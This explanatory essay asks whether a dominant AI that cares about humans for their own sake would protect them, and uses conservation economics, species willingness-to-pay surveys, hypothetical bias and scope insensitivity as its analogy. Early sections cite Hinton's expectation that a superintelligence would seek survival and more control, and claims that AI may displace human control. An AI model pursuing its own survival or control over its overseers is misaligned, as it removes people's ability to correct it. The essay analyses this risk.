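# Would a powerful agent that values a weaker species for its own sake actually protect it?

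## What it means to value a species for its own sake

Humans could kill every chimpanzee on Earth and have not done so. One reason is that many people want chimpanzees to exist, whether or not they are useful to people. To value a species for its own sake, or non-instrumentally, is to care in this way that it exists or fares well. Some argue that if AI systems become as dominant over people as people are over chimpanzees, people might survive for the same reason.

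Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, made the argument in an April 2023 television interview with Tucker Carlson. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, Musk planned to build an AI that would try to understand the universe, and he expected it to leave humans alive because they are "an interesting part of the universe". The news site ForkLog reported that, in the same interview, Musk argued that people could decide to hunt down all the chimpanzees, but they are glad that chimpanzees exist and try to protect their habitat.

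Musk has also used the same animals as a warning. In the 2018 interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them into a very small habitat, and that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with The Economist, he said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of people. These remarks are consistent with each other, because a species can owe its survival to the goodwill of a stronger one and still lose most of its land and all control over its future. A species in that position is less safe than the 2023 remark suggests.

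### Proposals for an AI that cares

Musk's AI would spare people more or less as a by-product of its curiosity. Two of the best-known AI researchers instead want developers to make caring about people a direct goal.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in August 2025 that AI needs a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to Fortune (2025), he expects a superintelligent system to want to survive and gain more control. He therefore thinks that a plan that relies on humans staying in charge will fail, and that the remaining option is for the system to care about the people it could push aside. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me,"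 he said (American University, 2025, *Hinton and AI*). Entrepreneur reported that he does not know how to build such an instinct but thinks researchers must work on it.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aspire to an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning life that can feel. He suspects that this would be easier to build than an AI that cares about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He cites human empathy for animals as a precedent, and thinks it arises because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself, since this is the most efficient way to do it. He granted that one might call this empathy too small, but said that it exists.

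Patel objected to making care for sentient life the target. He argued that there will eventually be trillions or quadrillions of AIs, so most sentient beings will be AIs and humans will be a very small fraction. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He also said that it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, and that if a powerful enough system pursued even a sensible goal like this one single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". Patel's objection seems to me worth taking seriously because it applies generally. An agent can care about a large class of beings and still do very little for any one kind within it.

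 Put more plainly, Patel's objection applies to any broad concern: an agent can care about all sentient life and still do little for humans.

The proposals also rest on different attitudes. A mother responds to what her baby wants, while people can be glad that chimpanzees exist without responding to what chimpanzees want. An AI that keeps people around because they are interesting may not value them for their own sake, because it has a use for them as objects of study, and that use could end.

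### Value, valuing and satisfaction

People discussing conservation often do not distinguish between the value a thing has in itself, the value an agent places on it, and the satisfaction the agent gets from it.

Intrinsic value, or value in itself, is supposed to belong to a thing regardless of anyone's attitude toward it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because it satisfies their needs, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers reach something that is good in itself and explains the goodness of everything before it. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing in absolute isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. Pleasure is the traditional candidate, but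 some philosophers include certain animal species. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club in 1892 to defend American wilderness, held a view of this kind about rattlesnakes, which he called "good for themselves" (quoted in Banzhaf 2016, *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*).

Even if Muir was right, it doesn't follow that rattlesnakes will be protected. On one popular analysis, a thing is intrinsically good if it is fitting to value it for its own sake, but people often fail to do what is fitting. Nor does protection follow from the fact that survival is good *for* the snakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain whose health is good for him, though one might well think it bad overall. An AI could know exactly what is good for humans without valuing them for their own sake, much as a pest controller can know what is good for rats.

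Someone's concern for the snakes could protect them, and that concern is a fact about the person's motives. An agent can care about something for its own sake even if it has no intrinsic value, and can ignore something that has a lot of it. In *A distinction in value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000) argue that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its relations to other things. For example, people care more about the last hundred animals of a species because they are rare, even though each may be no different from an animal of a common species. This is a problem for the weaker species, because an agent that valued humans for being rare would have no reason to want many of them.

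Disputes over dams led economists to the subject. Early in the twentieth century, Muir fought the damming of Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite, against the forester Gifford Pinchot, who wanted every resource used to serve the most people. Muir lost, and according to Banzhaf, natural resource economics stayed on Pinchot's side for decades. The ecologist Aldo Leopold thought that economics could not do justice to wildlife. He doubted that more than 5 percent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use. He complained that when people loved a species with no economic use, they invented an economic excuse to save it, such as the claim that insects would eat everyone up if the songbirds disappeared.

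John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, admired Leopold but drew a different conclusion. In a 1958 book on river development, he and a co-author had treated the beauty of wilderness as separate from economic efficiency. His 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered" made it part of economic efficiency. He argued that if people love a wild canyon, that love is already economic value and needs no further justification. The canyon's survival is part of their "real income", and its loss makes them poorer, even if they valued only the "mere existence" of natural variety. Economists now call this existence value.

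Krutilla had two further reasons for giving preservation more weight. First, damming a canyon is irreversible, so a society that leaves it wild keeps the option of building the dam later. Second, technology keeps finding substitutes for timber and ore, while markets supply too little unspoiled nature, and demand for it seemed to be growing.

On this view, though, the canyon matters only because someone would miss it. In *On the relation between ecosystem services, intrinsic value, existence value*, Davidson (2013) describes existence value as the satisfaction people may get from just knowing that nature exists. He distinguishes it from "warm glow", the satisfaction they may get from their own altruism towards nature, and argues that merging intrinsic value with such benefits confuses different concepts.

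Someone might want a species to survive for its own sake, or because they enjoy knowing that it exists. If the species dies out and nobody notices, the enjoyment continues, but anyone who cared about the species itself has lost what they cared about, even if they never find out. An agent that wanted only the satisfaction could get it from a convincing fake, or perhaps by altering its own feelings. Existence value is measured as what people would give up so that something continues to exist, apart from any use they make of it. This figure can include both motives and can't be used to tell them apart, since a person with either one might pay to keep the species alive.

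### What it costs to keep a species

The opportunity cost of protecting a species is what the stronger party gives up by leaving the species its home. For example, a farmer might own a pond that holds the last newts of their kind. If the farmer could earn another $300 a year by replacing the pond with wheat, that $300 is the opportunity cost of keeping the newts.

A neighbor who cares about the newts would pay the farmer up to $500 a year to leave the pond alone. This is her willingness to pay, or WTP. If she owned the pond and the farmer offered her money for the right to drain it, she might accept no less than $900 a year. This is her willingness to accept, or WTA. The two figures can differ even if she cares about the newts equally in both cases, because her wealth limits her WTP but not her WTA.

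While the farmer owns the pond, the newts can survive. The neighbor might pay the farmer $350 a year not to drain it, which leaves both of them better off. But if wheat prices rise until the drained pond would earn more than $500 a year, the neighbor will no longer be willing to pay enough to save it. The newts' safety margin is how far costs, mistakes or changes of mind can move against them before their protection fails. Here, the income from draining the pond could rise by $200 a year, from $300 to $500, before that happened. A false rumor of more newts in the next county could also end their protection if it cut the most the neighbor would pay to $250.

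Caring more about the newts does not always make them safer. If the neighbor becomes willing to pay ten times as much for them, $5,000 a year, but a developer offers the farmer $4,900 a year for the site, the newts' margin of safety shrinks to $100.

If the neighbor owns the pond, she makes the comparison herself and drains the pond once the wheat would bring in more than her $900. A powerful AI that cared about humans would be in roughly her position, with land and energy in place of the pond. The OECD similarly says that governments deciding how much nature to conserve will likely need to understand both its economic value and the opportunity cost of keeping it.

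### From caring to safety

Asking whether a powerful agent that values a weaker species would protect it assumes that the agent really does value the species. For AI this is a large assumption. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects it, arguing that AIs will probably end up with strange desires of their own and that human conservation is selective anyway. The chimpanzee argument fails if the assumption is false, but it is less obvious whether the argument works if the assumption is true. How humans treat other species is imperfect evidence on this, because humans are many agents with many motives and an AI might be a single agent with few.

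First, the concern could fail to protect the newts because it is too weak. A person can sincerely value newts for their own sake and still give up no more than four cents for them. Anyone who relies on that concern therefore needs to know how strong it is, and the amount the neighbor states in a survey may differ from what she would actually pay.

Then she has to spend the money. If fifty neighbors care about the pond, each may wait for the others to pay, a free-rider problem that Krutilla's argument already implied. Whatever they raise has to exceed what the farmer would earn from wheat, and it has to do so every year, because the farmer only needs to drain the pond once. Even then, the newts might die of a disease that paying the farmer would not prevent.

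Finally, the newts might be badly off even if the neighbor gets exactly what she wanted. If she cares only that the species exists, she will be satisfied with a dozen newts in a heated tank and will let the farmer have the pond.

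## How much people say they would pay to keep a species in existence

The neighbor who would pay $500 a year for newts is fictional. Real figures of this kind are hard to find because this kind of value leaves "no behavioral trace" (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*). Economists can estimate what fishing is worth to anglers from what they spend on rods and trips to the lake. But someone who likes knowing that newts exist, and never goes near the pond, buys nothing that would show how much they value them.

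Economists therefore ask people directly. In a contingent valuation survey, an interviewer describes something the government could provide, such as a protected lake, explains how people would pay for it, and asks whether the respondent would vote for it at a given price. Some surveys instead ask people to name the most they would pay, or to pick a sum from a card. The advantage of the yes-or-no vote is that people have no reason to misstate their preference if they believe that the result could influence the government and that everyone would have to pay. For example, someone who thinks the lake is worth $30 has no reason to vote against it at $20 or for it at $40.

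### A vote on an oil spill

The best-known survey of this kind followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The state was preparing to sue and wanted to know how much the damage mattered to Americans who cared about the Sound but didn't use it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) reported the results to Alaska's attorney general in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*.

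The team spent eighteen months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. In the final version, an interviewer talked to each respondent at home for about 40 minutes and spent almost half of that time explaining. Respondents saw maps and photographs and learned that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 of the area's one and a half million seabirds and sea ducks, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. The team deliberately kept the case for paying modest. For example, it showed nobody a picture of an oiled bird, and it counted "not sure" as a no.

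The interviewer then described a plan to prevent another such spill. For ten years, until all tankers had double hulls, two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax. Just before the vote, the interviewer listed reasons other people had given for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money.

Each respondent heard one of four prices, chosen at random. At $10, 67 percent voted for the plan. Support fell to 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120. A second question raised the price for people who had said yes and lowered it for people who had said no. A household that says yes to $30 and no to $60 presumably values the plan at something between the two. The pairs of answers let the team estimate how many households fall into each price range. The team counted every household at the bottom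 of its range so that the mean would err on the low side.

| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% | $0 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

The last column adds up to about $53.60. The 9 percent of households willing to pay the most account for two fifths of that total, while more than a quarter of households would pay nothing or less than $5. Some in that lowest group may have cared about the Sound but doubted that the escorts would work, or thought that Exxon should pay.

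The team also fitted a smooth curve to the answers, which gave a median of $30 and a mean of $97. The mean fell to $79 when the team allowed for a group of people who would pay nothing. Because the mean depends so much on the curve's shape for the few people willing to pay the most, the team based its headline figure on the median. Multiplying the median by 90.8 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. The cautious mean of $53.60 would have given $4.87 billion.

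The choice between the median and the mean also affects how much protection people buy. On these estimates, an escort plan that cost each household $50 would lose a referendum, because more than half of households value it at less than that. Yet the plan would be worth more to the public as a whole than it cost, because a minority of households value it at much more than $50.

The figures may be too low for two reasons. First, Americans already owned the Sound, so a better measure of their loss is the least compensation they would accept for it, which is at least as much as they would pay to prevent it. The team asked about paying because people tend to find the idea of selling their share of a public resource implausible. Second, the follow-up price question probably lowered the estimate, because someone who has just been quoted $30 may suspect that the government would waste the rest of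 a $60 tax. Another research center repeated the survey nationally two years later and got almost the same result.

Only 17 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to pay more than 1 percent of their income. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because the survey asked nobody to pay more than $250, so households earning over $25,000 could not agree to more than 1 percent. But in the first pilot survey, nobody was willing to pay $1,000.

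The Coast Guard later set up a program much like the one in the survey. Once, a tanker with steering trouble came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort ship pushed it away.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 spilled about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, economists working for the public trustees of the Gulf's natural resources ran a similar survey. Respondents were told that another such spill would cause damage within 15 years, and they voted on a program to prevent that damage. To test whether people would pay more to prevent more harm, the economists told some respondents only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. They told others about injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles as well.

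| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, all in person | 1,043 | 3,656 |
| Response rate | 75% | 48% |
| Payment | One-time tax | One-time tax |
| Votes in favor at the lowest price | 67% at $10 | 58% at $15 (longer list) |
| Votes in favor at the highest price | 34% at $120 | 28% at $435 (longer list) |
| Cautious mean per household | $53.60 | $136 (shorter list), $153 (longer list) |
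| National total | $2.8 billion (from the median) | $17.2 billion (from the $153 mean) |

Inflation accounts for part of the difference, since $53.60 in 1990 was worth a little over $90 by the time of the second survey. The two totals are also based on different averages. In both surveys, support fell steadily as the price rose, which suggests people took the price into account. The longer list of injuries raised the mean by $17, or one eighth, and economists disagree about whether that increase is large enough.

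Neither survey measured what people would pay to keep a species in existence. The Exxon Valdez focus groups had shown that people cared whether the spill could cause an extinction, so the interviewers assured respondents that none of the Alaskan birds was at risk of extinction. The $30 was for preventing a few years of harm to a wild place and to animals that would recover anyway.

### Prices for single species

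Many smaller surveys have asked about particular species. Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, collected 67 estimates from 31 American studies from 1983 to 2001. In 2006 dollars, the estimates range from about $8 to $350 per household.

In one study, Wisconsin households said they would pay $8 a year to prevent the loss of the striped shiner, a small fish, and $21 a year for the bald eagle. Averaged across studies, the annual figures were $12 for the squawfish, $40 for the sea otter, $56 for the whooping crane and $65 for owls. For a one-time payment, the figures were $61 for wolves and $240 for the humpback whale.

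The highest figure, $350, was also for bald eagles, but it came from visitors to an eagle reserve in Washington State who were asked about increasing the number of eagles by 300 percent. Several other high figures were for having more fish in a river. The sums for preventing the complete loss of a species are mostly well under $100 a year.

Richardson and Loomis used a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a study raises or lowers the result when the other features stay the same. People said they would pay more for a larger change in the population. Visitors to the area where the animals live would pay about 250 percent more than ordinary households. People would pay 115 to 180 percent more for a charismatic species, usually a large and appealing vertebrate, than for other species. Mail surveys gave lower values than interviews, and one choice experiment, in which people choose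 between packages of features, gave a value about $200 higher than the rest.

A formula of this kind lets a government estimate the value of a species without running a new survey, a practice called benefit transfer. In Richardson and Loomis's example, the formula puts a 50 percent increase in sea otters at about $88 per household in 2007. The formula multiplies the value by almost 2.8 for charismatic species, so without that multiplier the same increase would be valued at about $32 per household.

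When the two economists checked their formula against the original studies, its estimates were off by an average of 34 percent for annual payments and 45 percent for single payments. The charisma effect is less certain than the otter example suggests. It was statistically significant in the final versions of the formula, but not in the versions that included every variable. It is also hard to separate from the difference between fish and other species, because no fish in the sample counted as charismatic. The formula also implies that the amounts people would pay rise by 8 percent a year after inflation, doubling every nine years, which is hard to believe as a lasting trend in how much people care.

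### Charisma and danger

A later review, *The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019), analyzed 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries. It converted each estimate to a present value, the single payment today worth as much as all the yearly payments together. The average was $414 per household.

Pannell Discussions' *The worth of wildlife*, a summary by the co-author David Pannell, gives the range as $1 to $4,400, with an average of $572 for charismatic species and $106 for the others. This gap is wider than the one Richardson and Loomis found, but it compares unadjusted averages, and studies of elephants and pandas may differ in other ways from studies of less popular animals. Pannell also reports that the team had to leave out many surveys, some of which asked about "protecting" a species without specifying the threat or how likely the species was to die out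 otherwise.

Subroy and colleagues found that people would pay more for a species under threat. *Deriving a Benefit Transfer Function for Threatened and Endangered Species* (2018), a Swedish analysis of 52 studies, found that the threat to a species and its charisma together raise the amount people would pay. It also found that people in developed countries would pay more than people in developing countries, while Subroy and colleagues found no significant difference.

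The averages also depend on which animals economists choose to study. Lewis, Raynor and Richardson (2024) reviewed wildlife valuation in *The Nature of the Beast* and found that some species are studied heavily and others very little. They suggest that charisma, rarity and how much people use the animals play a large part in this. If so, $414 is an average for the kind of species economists tend to study. For an obscure beetle or moss, $106 is probably a better guide, and may still be too high.

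### Taking out the uses

Most of these figures combine the value people place on using a species with the value they place on its existence. People who would pay to save salmon may want to catch them, and people who would pay to save whales may want to watch them. An agent with no interest in fishing or tourism would have only the second reason to protect a species. Richardson and Loomis tried to separate the two by marking the species that people have no use for. Those were worth about $40 less per household than species with uses, a large difference given that many of the annual figures are below $80.

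Nobel, Lizin and colleagues (2020), in *Are biodiversity losses valued differently when they are caused by human activities?*, used only studies that measured non-use value separately, which gave them 159 estimates from 62 publications. They predict that, for non-use value alone, people would pay between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of GDP per person each year to avoid biodiversity losses caused by humans. This is two to four times the 0.1 percent used in two leading models of the economics of climate change for the loss of species or ecosystems, even though that figure includes use value.

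More surprisingly, they found that non-use value hardly depended on which habitats or groups of species a study was about. This might mean that charisma affects non-use value less than use value, but the evidence is weak because only about a fifth of the estimates were for particular groups of animals and most of the rest were for habitats.

Nobel and colleagues also found signs that people will pay more to prevent a loss if humans are the cause. Part of what people offer may therefore be meant to right a wrong, and they would not offer that part if the animals were dying of a natural disease. *Willingness to pay for other species' well-being*, a paper from the University of Oregon, proposes that when economists measure what people would pay to spare animals injury or illness after a disaster, they should subtract the part that comes from outrage at whoever caused it. The paper also notes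 that economists have mostly asked about the number of animals and the variety of species, and have little evidence on what people would pay for animals to live better lives.

### A share of income

A typical American household earns around $84,000 a year. A single payment of $414 is half a percent of that, and $106 is about an eighth of a percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, paying $414 once is equivalent to paying about $21 every year forever, or one four-thousandth of the household's income.

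If each of about 130 million American households paid $414, they would raise about $54 billion for one species, far more than governments spend on one. At $106 each, they would raise about $14 billion. Either amount is many times what the wheat farmer would pay for the newts' pond, though a species that needed land across several states could cost much more to keep.

Surveys usually present one species as if it were the only thing on offer, so the $54 billion shouldn't be multiplied by the number of species in danger. At $414 each, a thousand species would cost a household $414,000, or about five years' income. Carson and colleagues explain that people will pay less for a good the later it comes in a series, because they have less money left and already have some of what they wanted. The amount people will pay for a species may therefore depend as much on when it is offered as on how appealing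 it is. If an AI cared about all sentient life, what it would give up to protect humans would similarly depend on how many other species came first.

The share falls as people get richer. Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025), in *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, estimate that when income rises by 10 percent, willingness to pay for a species rises by 4.4 to 5.1 percent. If that holds over larger differences, a person with ten times the income would pay about three times as much, and the species' share of the budget would fall by more than two thirds. The species would get more money, but if land prices had risen along with incomes, people who wanted its habitat for something else could more easily outbid those who wanted to protect it.

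For critically endangered species, however, the same study found that willingness to pay rose by 11.35 percent for each 10 percent rise in income, so richer people would give up a slightly larger share of their income to save them. Conte and colleagues think this is because people can partly make up for having fewer of a common animal by buying other things, but find this harder when the animal is almost gone. A protector that behaved this way would be most willing to spend on a species only when few of its members were left.

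## How far the survey figures can be trusted

Most of the people whose answers produced the $414 average never had to pay anything. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon could have owed billions of dollars if a court had accepted answers like theirs, so the company hired economists to test the method. Those economists produced some of the best-known evidence against these surveys, and economists who had worked for Alaska wrote some of the best-known replies.

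### Saying and paying

Someone who tells an interviewer that she would pay $50 to save an owl doesn't have to hand over the money. She may overstate the amount because she wants to seem generous or hasn't thought about what she would have to give up. Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. To measure it, economists usually offer the same thing to two groups and make only one group pay. If the average is $20 in the group that doesn't have to pay and $10 in the group that does, the ratio of stated to real value is 2.

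List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values*, examined 29 such studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3. A few years later, Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, reviewed much of the same literature and found that the ratio of stated to actual values had a mean of 2.60 but a median of 1.35.

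The mean and the median differ so much because of a few extreme results. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54. The largest is about 25. Nobody has explained what the extreme cases have in common, so ignoring them or treating them as typical would be a mistake.

Reviewers also disagree about which experiments to count. List and Gallet included some in which people said how much compensation they would accept, and two results from one of these were at least 17 times the average of the others. That experiment used an open question for stated values and an auction for real ones, so part of the gap may come from the change of method. Murphy and colleagues left out compensation experiments and any comparison that used different methods for the stated and real values. These exclusions, along with a rule that both values had to be in money,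 cut their list from 59 studies to 28.

Penn and Hu (2018) used 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*. They found that people said they would spend, on average, almost twice what they did spend, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), a news release from Ohio State University. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) found a similar mean across 87 studies in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*. In both papers, the median was much lower than the mean.

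| Review | Studies | Mean ratio of stated to real value | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | Almost 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

Economists have found ways to shrink the gap. One is "cheap talk", in which the interviewer warns people that respondents tend to exaggerate and asks them not to. In Penn and Hu's data, this removed 41 percent of the gap. Telling people that their answers matter removed 95 percent, and asking them afterwards how certain they were removed 99 percent. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 with a correction and 1.58 without one.

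Surveys about species are probably less accurate than the 99 percent figure suggests. A researcher who asks people how certain they are has to decide how sure someone must be before a yes counts. In an experiment with real payments, the researcher can find the cutoff that makes the two groups match. A survey about an obscure beetle has no real payments to match, and the right cutoff for the beetle may be different.

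Most of the experiments were also about things people can take home, such as strawberries or baseball cards. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average overstatement for such goods at just 21 percent. Reviews disagree about whether the gap is larger for public goods. Several find that it is, as one might expect for wildlife, which people don't buy and have little practice in pricing. Others find no difference or the reverse, and in Atozou and colleagues' data the medians for the two kinds of goods are almost identical.

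The real payments are not a perfect standard either. When the good is public, the real payment is often a donation, and a person who values owls at $20 may donate $5 and hope that others will pay the rest. Comparing her donation with her survey answer would then overstate how much she exaggerated. But people who know that an experimenter is watching may pay more than they would at home, so Hu thinks the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

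Murphy and colleagues mainly found that the gap grows with the amount people state. In one version of their model, a stated $10 corresponds to about $10 in real money, but a stated $32.50 corresponds to only about half its face value. If this pattern held at higher amounts, a figure like $414, which is higher than any stated value in their data, would greatly overstate what people would really pay. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because experiments in which people exaggerate a lot tend to produce large stated values. It also depends on the model, since in the simplest version stated values are already 1.84 times real ones at a stated value of about $7.

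Defenders of the oil spill surveys reply that these ratios may not apply to them, because respondents were voting on a tax that they had some reason to think the government might impose. This argument is reasonable, but nobody could test it by actually collecting the money. If the ratios do apply, dividing $414 by 1.41 leaves $294, and dividing it by 3 leaves $138. Across 130 million households, either amount would still add up to a lot of money for one species.

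### 2,000 birds or 200,000

Dividing by two or three doesn't help if the answers have little to do with what people are paying for. Rick Dunford, one of the economists Exxon hired, read in a newspaper that more birds had died by landing in ponds of waste oil in the middle of the United States than in the Exxon Valdez spill. Dunford, William Desvousges and their colleagues wrote a questionnaire about a rule that would make the owners cover the ponds, and gave it to people in two shopping malls near Atlanta. Some read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Desvousges expected the survey to pass this test.

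| Birds saved each year | Mean stated payment | Median stated payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

This is scope insensitivity, in which the stated value of a good barely changes even when its amount changes greatly. Individual answers ranged from nothing to over $1,000, but each group had more than 280 of them. If people had been willing to pay even $50 more for a hundred times as many birds, the team would very likely have noticed.

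In a second experiment by the same team, people asked to name a sum offered an average of $129 to reduce the damage from small oil spills and $81 to reduce the damage from all spills, including large ones. Answers also varied with the form of the question. When people had to say yes or no to a price, 34 percent agreed to pay $1,000, but only 3 percent offered that much when naming their own figure.

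In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* (1999), the psychologists Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade suggest that people who read about dying birds picture a single bird, have a feeling about it, and then choose a sum of money that expresses the feeling. The picture is the same whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000, so the number doesn't affect the answer. On this account, the answer shows that people dislike birds dying in oil, and roughly how much compared with other things of the same kind, but it doesn't show the most they would pay to protect the birds.

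In one experiment, 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco judged 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said how much they would pay for a solution. Others rated how important the problem was, how strongly they supported the solution, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The problems ranked in nearly the same order on all four questions. The correlation between the ranking by payment and the ranking by political support was 0.84, about as high as it could be given the noise in each ranking.

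This alone doesn't count against the economists, who would also expect people to pay more for what they think is more important. The bird result is better evidence, because the price people would pay to save birds should ordinarily rise when the number of birds rises a hundredfold, even if their rating of the issue's importance could reasonably stay the same. Kahneman and colleagues accept that their account might be true of survey answers but not of decisions with real consequences, though they suspect that feelings drive many of those decisions too.

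The bird study also has weaknesses. People filled in a form at a shopping mall, whereas interviewers for the Alaska survey spent 40 minutes in each home. Critics also pointed out that the form described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the population. These percentages would have told anyone who wanted the birds to go on existing that their survival was not at risk in any of the three cases.

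*The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* offers a more general defense of these answers. It argues that the value people place on a good's existence may grow more and more slowly as the amount of the good increases. If someone wants there to be ducks, the first few thousand supply most of what she values, and another hundred thousand add little. Her answers would then be consistent even though they barely change with the number of ducks. That would be worse for the ducks than a mistake, because she might correct a mistake when she saw the numbers side by side.

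Richard Carson, who had worked on the Alaska survey, denied that scope insensitivity was typical. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys* he argued that respondents notice differences in how policies are described, and noted that oil and chemical companies had sponsored much of the criticism. In many later surveys people offered significantly more for more of the good, and the longer list of injuries in the Gulf of Mexico survey also raised the average offer.

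But passing such a test can depend on the statistics. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 120 sets of yes-or-no answers from 51 articles. In 22 percent of comparisons between two prices, more people said yes to the higher one. At the highest price in each survey, an average of 23 percent still said yes, so the data give little idea of how much those people would pay. One standard way of dealing with this gives averages about four times as high as the cautious method that produced the $53.60 for Prince William Sound.

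The team then repeated 52 comparisons between groups whose answers ought to differ in a known direction. Nine of these were tests of scope, and others compared, for example, real and hypothetical payments. The difference was significant in 60 percent of the comparisons with the cautious method and 37 percent with the standard one. Many of the comparisons that failed may have done so only because the samples were too small, since larger samples gave more precise results. But whether a survey "passed" can also depend on how the economists calculated the averages.

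A statistically significant difference can also be very small. If people had valued 200,000 birds at $85 and 2,000 birds at $80, a large enough survey would have detected the difference, but hardly anyone would have found it reassuring. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies that let them judge whether the increase in value was large enough. In two of them, people's answers did not vary enough. The third had passed the usual test, but they argued that its increase was also too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had run that third survey, disputed the criteria in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016).

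It is hard to say what "large enough" means, because nobody knows how quickly a person's interest in more birds should fade. One proposal is to ask people about the added injuries separately. In the Gulf survey, the longer list of injuries raised the average amount people would pay by $17. Economists could ask another group to suppose that the government was already preventing everything on the shorter list, and ask what they would pay to prevent the rest. An answer near $17 would be consistent with the survey. An answer of $100 would mean that people value the dolphins and turtles a good deal when they think about them separately, but give them little weight at the end of a list.

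### One species or seventeen hundred

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, had already reported a result of this kind from a telephone survey experiment with Vancouver residents. They asked one group how much it would pay for a broad set of environmental services, from protecting wildlife to preparing for disasters. They then asked how much of that sum should go to disaster preparation, and how much of that portion to rescue equipment and staff. A second group started with disaster preparation, and a third was asked only about rescue equipment and staff.

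| | Asked about everything first | Asked about disasters first | Asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparation | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People offered about the same amount for whatever they heard about first. They valued the rescue equipment at $123 on its own, almost nine times the $14 they gave it as part of the larger package. Economists call this embedding. Having less money left cannot explain much of the difference, since a household that has promised $122 to other causes is only slightly poorer. The other services might partly replace rescue equipment, but it's hard to see how cleaner air would make it that much less useful.

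Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction, the warm glow of giving. If a person can get that feeling by supporting one good cause, she has no reason to pay much more for a larger cause that includes the first. They thought this invalidated the survey method.

Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, objects that critics have confused "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the satisfaction people get from actually giving money, with feeling good about a promise they never have to keep. In Bishop's example, a woman can't donate to help grizzly bears, but a stranger gives exactly what she would have given. If she is better off than if nobody had given it, she cares about the bears. Now suppose that she donates, but another donor gives that much less, so the bears gain nothing. If she is still better off, she values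 the giving itself. Most donors may well have both motives. Bishop argues that warm glow is a real benefit and should be counted in the total.

He also doubts that free good feelings cause embedding, because the same inconsistencies appear with ordinary goods that have no moral appeal and in experiments where people spend real money. This suggests that surveys aren't uniquely bad, but it doesn't make their figures any steadier, since people's real spending also seems to depend on how the choice is packaged.

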